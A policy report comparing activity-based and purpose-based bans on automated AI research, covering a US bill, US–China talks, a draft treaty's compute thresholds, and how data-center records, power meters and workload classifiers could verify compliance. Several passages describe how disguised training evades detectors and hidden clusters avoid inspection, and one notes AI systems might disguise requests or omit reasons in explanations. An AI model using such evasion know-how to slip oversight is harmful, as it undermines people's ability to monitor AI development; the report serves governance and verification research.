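# Activity-based versus purpose-based prohibitions on automated AI research

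## Two ways to write a ban on automated AI research

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to develop AI by proposing experiments, writing the code for them, running them and judging the results. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time as the model processes data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A research agent is a frontier model connected to tools, such as a code editor and a queue of computing jobs, and allowed to work through a research task over many steps. It uses computing both for its own inference and for the experiments it launches, which are often training runs.

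The worry behind proposals to restrict automated AI research is recursive self-improvement. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as AI systems taking over meaningful parts of designing and training their successors, so that each generation might build the next faster than people could. A flaw in one generation's goals might then pass to the next before anyone noticed.

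Outsiders cannot easily tell how far AI research has been automated. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that several frontier laboratories report that AI produces most of their new code, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. They also found no systematic reporting on how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs. Experts disagree about where this is heading. Participants in a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or to level off. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), new data may not settle the matter, because the rival views rest on different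 assumptions about how AI research works. A government that waits for proof of runaway progress may therefore not get it in time, though acting early could mean restricting something harmless.

CSET counts any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development as automation. That definition suits a workshop, but in a ban it would cover an engineer who accepts a suggested line of code, so a drafter needs a narrower one.

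### Activity rules and purpose rules

An activity rule prohibits certain acts, whatever the reason for them. A purpose rule prohibits work because of its aim, expected effect or subject.

One American bill contains both kinds of ban. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version a day later. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally treats a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and the size of a training run is usually measured by its total operations. The bill would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning (further training a finished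 model) a system over that threshold, or deploying one not yet released, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. This is an activity-based rule because an inspector can tell whether a breach occurred from the operation count and the date of the work, regardless of the developer's intentions.

The permanent ban in the same bill works differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, can easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers can't tell by counting whether a system meets this definition. Before it exists, they can only forecast what it will be able to do, so the ban operates as a purpose rule based on expected effect. The House version would also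 restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, which requires a second forecast. Some of its criminal penalties apply to reckless breaches, so a court would have to determine what the developer knew about the risk.

Counting is much easier than judging purpose, but Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, gives the main reason to base a ban on purpose. Progress in AI comes from computing power, data and algorithms, and a limit on computing power alone leaves the other two free to advance. Much of the work on algorithms also uses little computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate by his colleague Peter Barnett, who studied the algorithmic innovations used in two well-known models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide,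 or around 10²¹ FLOP in total, which is one ten-thousandth of the bill's threshold.

### Aim, expected effect and field

Purpose rules come in three versions, which drafts often fail to distinguish. An inspector can consider what the researcher is trying to achieve (the aim test), what the work is likely to produce (the expected-effect test), or what field it belongs to (the field test). The three tests can lead to different rulings on the same experiment.

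Suppose a research agent writes a new optimizer, the part of the training procedure that decides how far, and in which direction, to move each parameter after each batch of data. A better optimizer reaches the same performance with less computing. To test the new one, the agent uses it to train a small language model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (word fragments) of text, does the same with a standard optimizer, and compares the errors. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. One run therefore takes about 6 × 10⁸ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and twenty runs with varied settings take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, some 800,000 times less than 10²⁵.

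The experiment could take place at a hospital or at a frontier laboratory. At the hospital, a technical group wants a cheap model that sorts radiology reports on the hospital's own computers, and it plans to publish its findings. Outside reviewers think the group's optimizer would also work on very large models. At the frontier laboratory, a team wants to cut the cost of its next flagship model, but reviewers think the team's optimizer will stop helping as models grow. Both groups use a research agent that runs on a frontier model.

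| Rule | Hospital group | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: no training above 10²⁵ FLOP | Lawful | Lawful |
| Activity: no research agents on frontier models | Banned | Banned |
| Purpose, by aim: no work meant to advance general AI capability | Lawful | Banned |
| Purpose, by expected effect: no work likely to advance general AI capability | Banned | Lawful |
| Purpose, by field: no research on training algorithms | Banned | Banned |

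The aim test and the expected-effect test give opposite results here, even though the code on the two sites could be nearly identical. Both tests have problems. An inspector can't observe aim directly and has to infer it from instructions, budgets and correspondence. Research agents complicate this. If a manager types "lower our training costs" and the agent then chooses to work on optimizers, the aim might be the manager's broad one or the narrow one that the agent wrote in its plan. Sarma and colleagues report that people still set the agenda in every disclosed case, so there is at least a human instruction to read. If that changed, an aim test would be much harder to apply.

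A test based on expected effect does not rely on anyone's honesty, but it does require a forecast, and forecasts about research are poor. Scher, discussing a scheme in which laboratories register their research plans in advance, concedes that the downstream effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. He also cites evidence that bears on the optimizer. Practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments scale badly, and Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that several of the most consequential algorithmic advances bring different benefits at small and large scale. A reviewer who sees only the small runs may have to guess how an idea will perform at large scale. The drafter must also decide how probable an effect must be to count as "likely", and whether to judge the work by what reviewers expected beforehand or by its actual effects.

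The field test is the easiest to apply, because a reviewer can read the code and see that it concerns optimizers. The hard part is choosing the label. A ban on research into "training algorithms" would cover both experiments. A ban on "frontier AI research" might well not cover a model of 100 million parameters, and the hospital could fairly call its project medical informatics. Whoever writes the list of fields decides most cases in advance, including ones nobody had in mind.

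Scher's own paper shows how easily the tests blend. He describes the restrictions in his institute's draft agreement as focused on research "likely to advance the state of frontier AI capabilities", which is a test of expected effect, but his examples are fields, such as frontier AI research, general-purpose capabilities research and perhaps chip design. Later he imagines an automated code reviewer that flags a program as restricted because it "implements a novel training algorithm". That tests the program's field and novelty without predicting its effect. He also suggests banning work that would endanger the monitoring system, such as methods for training a model across scattered sites, which is a test of effect on the agreement rather than on AI capability. Scher says he leaves the boundary of restricted research undecided because his subject is how to check compliance. But he also observes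 that how easily inspectors can classify a job on a chip depends on how the agreement defines the restriction, so the checks cannot be designed far ahead of the definition.

### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have not announced any joint limit on automated AI research. At their September 2026 summit at the White House, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging best practices for testing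 advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes. No written statement after the talks included this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it, and that they still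 had to decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. So even a short promise about conduct, with no mention of research, has left its key terms undefined.

Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times, quotes Trump as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but VOA quotes him as opposing "anything to control or stifle" the technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and China objected.

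Pressure for something firmer has come largely from inside the industry and from Congress. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a slowdown now, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The statement leaves open what a pacing rule would restrict, including whether it would define the restricted work by activity or by purpose.

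Fist and Khan, policy analysts at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took up that gap with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose that governments set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed one, incentives would move its resources away from the riskiest research. The threshold might rest on something countable, but "riskiest research" is a purpose category and would need one of the three tests. Fist and Khan say they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. They also describe the AI Incident Reporting Act, a June 2026 bill that would require developers to report on an internal model that has shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The bill would not ban anything, but it is an early attempt to describe automated research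 in statutory language.

The Sanders and Casar bills went to committee and have not become law. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the legislation when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of models before release, so the legislation's prospects under this president look poor.

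### Three questions for every rule

States that compete this hard will not take each other's word, so the literature gives a lot of space to verification. Scher uses the term for any method that makes one party justifiably more confident that another is following the agreed rules, and he lists 28 candidates, from whistleblower channels to automated code review. This report asks three questions about verification for each proposal and precedent in turn.

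A job log with an operation count might show a breach of a training ceiling, and an email might show a breach of a purpose test. For some rules, no record would show a breach, because the breach consists of a judgment that someone makes afterwards.

Work can escape a ban because the rule does not forbid it, as the 10²⁵ threshold does not forbid the optimizer experiment, or because the work is forbidden but goes undetected. Tighter wording helps only with the first problem. A ban by expected effect covers the optimizer experiment, but Scher considers a cluster of eight H100s too small for any known method to detect reliably. Scher also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring them closely raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people closely.

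Three of the five rules in the table would stop the hospital group's otherwise lawful experiment, two of them for reasons unrelated to anything the project was likely to cause. Scher lists suppression of legitimate research, along with political repression and surveillance overreach, among the ways states could misuse his own mechanisms.

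## What data-center records can and cannot show

Computing centers log their work for purposes such as billing, repairs and capacity planning. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) presents such logs from a research cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The logs cover each job's use of ordinary processors and graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), along with memory use, file-system activity and physical monitoring data. A commercial AI data center may also hold its customers' code, models and prompts. This material mostly describes what the machines did and includes very little about the purpose of the work.

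### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme for using such records, and much of the later research cites it. Organizations would confidentially declare the large computing clusters they own and the work they run on them, including model parameters, data and code. Inspectors would have two tasks.

One task is to check that the declared work follows the rules. An organization might lie, so inspectors have to confirm that the declared job ran and produced the declared model or output. It might also tell the truth and still break the rules, for instance by declaring a deployment and hoping nobody notices that it lacks a required approval. So inspectors also have to test whether the models, data and code have the properties the rules require.

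Inspectors must also check for undeclared work, which means accounting for all the computing in known data centers and looking for undeclared data centers. A cheater will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest, so the scheme is only about as strong as that check.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, and a full version of any one layer could in principle do both tasks:

- security features built into AI chips
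- taps on the network connections between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Only the chip, network and sensor layers use data-center records. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around these three until engineers have done substantial further work on them. The personnel layers are closer to ready, though their effectiveness is unclear.

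The scheme covers only rules that a drafter can express as measurable properties of models, data and code. It does not cover a ban on work intended to advance AI unless a drafter defines that intention in measurable terms. The scheme is also limited to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The optimizer experiment in the previous section is far smaller. Its twenty runs of 6 × 10¹⁷ operations each would take ten hours on one Nvidia H100 running at a third of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

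### From power draw to written plans

The more directly a record describes the purpose of the work, the easier it usually is to falsify. An operator would have trouble faking a building's electricity use but can write anything in a research plan.

**Power.** An inspector can put a meter on a supply cable and read it without trusting any hardware or software that the operator controls. The basic relation is

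P = r × F + P₀

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs and P₀ is overhead such as cooling. The meter gives only P. The cost r changes with the kind of arithmetic, the place where the data sits and the chip's voltage, so a large amount of cheap work can draw the same power as a small amount of expensive work.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much work an operator could hide when inspectors don't know exactly how much energy each operation uses. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 operations, and each might use from 1.0 to 1.2 units of energy. Inspectors must accept any total up to 1,200 units. If the declared work really used 1,000, the operator could use the other 200 for 200 hidden operations at one unit each.

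From measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers put the worst case for hidden computation at 1.16 times everything the machine could have computed at the declared numerical precision. The ratio can exceed one because the chip does some low-precision arithmetic faster. That worst case assumes that every unknown quantity favors the cheater at once, but a schedule built to match honest energy use still hid at least 0.41. Under the strictest conditions, which include letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the bound fell to 0.059. If the same fraction held for a data center with 10,000 chips, it could hide up to the output of 590 chips, and the optimizer experiment needs one.

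The timing of power draw carries more information than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, which gives the power draw a regular beat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that beat in simulated data in a companion paper, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate, using a meter that takes two readings a second. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

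These figures apply to one dominant training run. In the standard simulation, the data center also ran eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background, whether or not the operator was cheating. The method therefore treats small experiments as normal. It also detects any load with a similar cycle, so an inspector still has to infer that the load is training.

**Network traffic.** The taps that Baker and colleagues describe would record the data passing between chips. Inspectors could use these records to determine how many chips worked together and how much data they exchanged, and compare both with the declared job. An experiment on one chip produces no such traffic.

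**Scheduler entries.** The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to machines. A typical entry lists the account that requested the job, the number of chips, the start and end times and a job name. An inspector can use the chip count and run time to calculate the most computing the job could have done. A job on 1,000 H100s for 24 hours can't exceed about 8.6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of a 10²⁵ threshold, whatever the chips were doing. The account may show which team ran the job, and the team's usual work is a hint about its purpose. The user chooses the job name, so it may not describe the work accurately.

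GPUs report readings such as utilization, memory use, temperature and clock speed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such readings, taken once a second. These readings show how hard a chip worked and in what rhythm, but the kind of job has to be inferred from that rhythm.

**Code and configuration files** show the method. For the optimizer experiment, they would settle a field test but not an aim test. They also don't prove that anybody ran the code, so inspectors would have to match each version to a job. For large jobs, Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning part of the work to see whether it gives the declared result.

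**Model identity.** A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes. A hash of a model's parameters could establish which model ran on a chip. This matters for a rule about frontier models, but the hash doesn't show what the model was used for, since the same model can draft a letter or design an optimizer. The hash also can't show how capable the model is, which requires separate testing.

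Of the records that systems generate as they work, prompts and tool calls come closest to showing purpose. A prompt shows what a person asked for, and a tool call shows what an agent did in response, such as editing a file or launching a job. Tool calls are firmer evidence because they can be checked against other records. For example, a call that starts a training run should match a scheduler entry. An agent's written explanation of its choices has no matching record and may leave out the considerations that mattered.

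A written plan may state the purpose outright, but it establishes only what its author told reviewers on a certain date. Inspectors have to infer whether the author was sincere, and they can test that inference by comparing the plan with the jobs that followed. For example, repeated tests of how an optimizer performs on ever larger language models would look odd under a plan for cheap medical image sorting.

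### What a signature adds

Each entry in a signed log has a digital signature, a code that a person or device calculates from the entry and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the entry and that nobody has changed it since.

Attestation applies this method to the state of a machine, such as the software it has loaded. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. If the chip also stores a secret key that its owner can't read or replace, the approved software can sign statements about what the chip is doing.

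Without protection against tampering, chip counters are weak evidence when the chip's owner may try to deceive the monitor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that software under the operator's control reads the counters, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari say their own method would need three safeguards: the monitor must get its readings from a source the owner can't alter, it must sign them in a way that exposes replays, and the chip must check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to Kimpson and colleagues, tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters and attested monitoring software don't yet exist.

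Even a perfect signature doesn't show that a log is complete. If each entry carries a number and a fingerprint of the entry before it, inspectors can detect a deletion from the middle. They can't detect a job that ran on a machine with its logging switched off or on a machine outside the scheme. If 9,000 of a company's 10,000 chips produce flawless signed logs, inspectors have learned nothing about the other 1,000. To support a claim that a log is complete, they would need a count of the chips. Baker and colleagues also call for random inspections for tampering unless the chips are tamper-proof.

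Data-center records also leave open why anyone did the work. A signature on a plan proves who signed it and when, but not that the plan is true. Signing still helps inspectors judge purpose indirectly, because it stops a laboratory from rewriting its plans and prompts after an inspector starts asking questions.

Records that reveal more about a computation's purpose also expose more secrets, such as a laboratory's methods or a hospital's patient data. A feature called Confidential Computing might reduce this problem. Each party encrypts its information and allows only one agreed program, on specific hardware, to read it. The inspector's test then runs on the laboratory's data, neither side sees the other's material, and the hardware signs the result. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy technology. However, Baker and colleagues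 expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

### Experiments in recognizing workloads

Since counters and power readings don't directly identify the job, researchers have trained classifiers (programs that sort examples into categories) to infer it. The early work aimed to help computing centers match jobs to suitable machines. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) labelled 3,430 jobs from the MIT cluster and tried to identify, from about a minute of GPU readings, which of 26 kinds of neural network each job used. Their random forest, a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, did best on a minute from the middle of the job. It did worse on the opening minute, perhaps because loading data produces similar readings for every network.

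This work shows that readings can reveal differences between networks when nobody is trying to hide them. Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that classifiers can separate AI from other computing, but every labelled job was an AI training job, so it doesn't test that claim.

Rahman and Tajdari asked whether a GPU is training a model, which is what a regulator would ask. Their data came from 867 training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 inference runs, and 185 other runs, such as scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Gargiulo and Kulp instead clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, where the operator's software could not reach it. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and sorted the recordings into training, inference, and non-AI.

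In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of an H200 GPU while it did its declared work. He then fitted a detector that raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, instead of trying to recognize training.

| Experiment | Data | Question | Result on ordinary work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs | Which of 26 networks? | 93.0% correct | No disguises in the data |
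| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | Training or not? | 98.2% correct, 3.06% false alarms (all runs, disguised ones included) | 43–87% caught for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | Training, inference or non-AI? | 97% correct | At least 99% caught for three unfamiliar disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
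| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings | Declared or undeclared? | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows caught |

The results on disguised training are the most useful, because an operator under a treaty would have a reason to hide training. Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on 20 families of disguise, leaving one family out of its training data each time. It caught 95.2% of disguised training on average, or 92.2% including disguises by people who had studied how the classifier works. Large jobs were harder to hide than small ones, and the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several GPUs. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of the disguise that was hardest to detect in their tests to at least 98% by also checking for a brief dip in power when the model's parameters change. Their four disguises also slowed training by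 28% to 69%.

High accuracy in one experiment may not carry over to another site. Kimpson tested two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp on recordings from his own H200, the chip model they had used. The version toughened against disguises mistook every recording of the chip reading prompts for training. The original version made that mistake only 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden training run entirely. An inspector could not have predicted either outcome from the published accuracy figures alone.

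Kimpson's method avoids some of this trouble, but its alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged training runs that discarded every update and so produced no improved model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove a violation. The detector can also miss hidden training if an operator corrupts the recordings of declared work that the method relies on. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model. If the rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held across 10,000 chips, there would be more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

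For automated AI research, the larger difficulty is that recognizing training does little to identify the research. A research agent's inference may look like a customer-support chatbot's, and the training runs it launches may look like a hospital's. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore holds that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be hard to enforce by classifying chip activity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), developers are also getting more capability from extra computing during inference, and inference may come to look more like training on the chip.

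### Reading prompts, and the problem of rare events

Prompts, outputs and tool calls give a classifier much better evidence than power draw does. AI companies already run classifiers on this content to detect prohibited uses of their services. Scher thinks adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the classifier covers everything would be hard. He also warns that users or AI systems might disguise their requests, much as people already get around other safeguards. He gives no measured accuracy for a classifier that recognizes AI research, so it may not match the figures in the table.

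When violations are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag far more lawful sessions than prohibited ones. Suppose a data center handles 1,000,000 sessions with AI models in a month, and 100 of them are prohibited research. The classifier catches 95% of the prohibited sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones.

- Prohibited sessions flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Lawful sessions flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

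Inspectors get 10,094 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real violation. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 2,500 hours, or more than a year of full-time work for one person. For half of the flags to be real violations, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on where inspectors use the classifier. If 100,000 of the million sessions were prohibited, as might happen at a laboratory that ignored a ban, the same classifier would produce 95,000 true flags and 9,000 false ones, so about 91% of the flags would be correct. This is a reason to concentrate monitoring on organizations with the skills and equipment for frontier research, though it leaves the rest of the world with less scrutiny.

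Inspectors could also count flags by account. If one account ran all 100 prohibited sessions in the original example, it would collect about 95 flags, while an ordinary account with 100 sessions would collect about one. But classifiers make more mistakes on sessions that resemble prohibited ones. The hospital group's sessions about its optimizer contain the same vocabulary and code as the frontier laboratory's, so under a rule based on aim, the hospital could collect nearly as many flags while doing nothing wrong. Most of the false suspicion would therefore fall on lawful researchers in neighboring fields, and a reviewer would need evidence from outside the session to clear them.

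### Data centers that nobody declares

Every method so far works only on machines that inspectors know about. Scher regards secret data centers as the hardest problem for a research ban. A covert project could use one to run AI systems that generate ideas and write the code, and to test those ideas.

Automation makes secret AI research harder to detect. While the research still needs skilled people, a secret project has to recruit them, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If AI systems could do all the research, a project would need far fewer accomplices, and Scher expects that its main requirement would then be computing power. Running the AI systems takes relatively few chips.

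Inspectors might look for missing chips instead of suspicious work. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping a registry of AI chips and inspecting the chips to confirm that nobody has moved them to an undeclared site. National intelligence agencies could search for the sites themselves, with satellite images as a supplement. These methods suit facilities with thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller clusters because covering them would mean intruding on ordinary computing and measuring much more precisely. They also expect violations to become easier as chips and algorithms improve, and doubt that any agreement could maintain a fixed limit indefinitely.

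A covert project that found a better training method in a small hidden cluster might still want to use it on a large one, and most large clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore proposes reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for methods new to the inspectors. The review would not catch a project that did both its research and its training in hidden data centers.

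## A ceiling on training compute: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

A limit on training compute is easier to check against data-center records than most rules are, because a scheduler entry puts an upper bound on the computing that a job could have done. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a complete treaty text based on such a limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward superintelligence until developers can pursue it safely, which may take decades. It defines superintelligence as an AI so far beyond human cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

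### The thresholds

The draft sorts training runs by their total operations.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval, listed techniques only | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 2 years |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | More than 73 days |

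The ceiling is lower than the compute used to train leading models at the time, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling this low because nobody knows what scale of training produces a dangerous model, and because they wanted a margin in case algorithms improved.

Post-training is further training of a finished model, and the draft applies the term to any training of a model that existed before the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had openly released many of them. No treaty could stop people from running those copies, so the separate limit on post-training is meant only to prevent large modifications. Small modifications would mostly fall below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for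 the original training, and 1% of a 10²⁵ FLOP run is exactly 10²³ FLOP. The limit also applies to each run, and the definitions don't specify whether successive runs on one model add up. A developer might therefore try to improve an old model in steps of just under 10²² FLOP, none of which would need approval.

Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, so a developer could try to lower its compute total by counting two 8-bit operations as one 16-bit operation. The draft agreement prevents this by setting the official total at the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

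For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit all the training code and an estimate of the total operations before starting, and give supervised access to all the training data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or require changes. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the agreement's technical body could ask for saved copies of the model and order a pause if it saw worrying behavior.

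The November draft makes refusal the default. An earlier version, published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less strict. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, that would count as approval, although the agency could extend the deadline as often as it liked.

The list of techniques could stop harmless work. Suppose the hospital group from the earlier example wants to train its full radiology model with its new optimizer, using 2 × 10²² FLOP. The inspectors would have to refuse because the new optimizer isn't on the list, even if everyone agreed that the model could only read scans.

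### Sixteen chips

The thresholds would mean little if anyone could train in private, so the draft also limits computing capacity outside monitored sites to 16 H100-equivalents per cluster. An H100-equivalent is a rate of 990 TFLOP/s, or 990 trillion operations per second, which is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would come near the limit. The drafters chose the number to fit the training thresholds:

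- Combined speed: 16 × 990 = 15,840 TFLOP/s, or 1.584 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second
- Time to 10²² FLOP: 10²² ÷ (1.584 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- Time to 10²⁴ FLOP: 100 times as long, or about two years

These times assume the chips run at their full 16-bit peak. Scher and colleagues get the same figures by assuming 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips do twice as fast, at half the peak rate. If the chips ran at a third of their 16-bit peak, as assumed earlier for the optimizer experiment, the times would be 22 days and six years.

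A lawful private cluster could thus pass the reporting threshold in a week but would need years to reach the ceiling. At the same full speed, a hidden cluster of 100 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, and one of 1,000 chips in 12 days. The drafters expect that inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Clusters of a few dozen to several hundred chips are therefore the most awkward, because they could breach the ceiling within a year and are hard to find. The article on chips gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the rollout plan in an appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. That is long enough for a hidden cluster of 50 to reach the ceiling, which would take about eight months.

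A cheater could instead spread the work over many small clusters, each within the limit. The definition of a cluster covers this, since chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together on one job. Proving that separate clusters worked together is harder. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), one of the draft's four authors, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run would create, though he thinks competent adversaries might be able to disguise it.

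### Checking how chips are used

At monitored sites, inspectors would verify chip use continuously. The draft lists tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, declarations of each workload, and reruns of declared work. If none of these methods gave enough assurance, the operator would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they were off.

The inspectors' main task would be to distinguish training from inference on existing models, which the draft permits. The draft's clearest example of a tool for this is a limit on bandwidth, the amount of data that a connection can carry each second. Chips that train a model together must repeatedly combine their corrections to its parameters. If the model has 100 billion parameters and each correction takes two bytes, a server must exchange about 200 gigabytes at every step. That takes 64 seconds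 over a 25-gigabit connection, whereas large training runs normally complete a step in under half a minute, and often in a few seconds. A server that answers users' questions sends only a few kilobytes of text per answer. Slow connections between servers would therefore severely slow large-scale training but leave much ordinary use unaffected.

This works with the algorithms of 2025. It would work less well if groups of chips could train separately for longer before combining results, so the draft restricts research on methods that allow this. The slow cables would also hamper training that the inspectors had approved. A site that did both kinds of work would need some chips with fast connections, and inspectors would have to watch those chips closely.

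For a declared run, the records that would show a breach are fairly ordinary. If a scheduler entry shows 2,000 H100s working for ten days, they could have done 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed, which is over the ceiling, or 5.7 × 10²³ at a third of full speed, which is under it. To tell which, an inspector would need the training code, the amount of data the model processed and perhaps a partial rerun, none of which depends on anyone's motives.

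A data center with 100,000 H100s could pass the ceiling in less than three hours, so periodic visits would find a violation only after the developer had finished the model and could have copied it. Scher and colleagues eventually want built-in chip features to provide continuous monitoring, but they think robust versions are two to five years away, so inspectors would need constant physical access at first.

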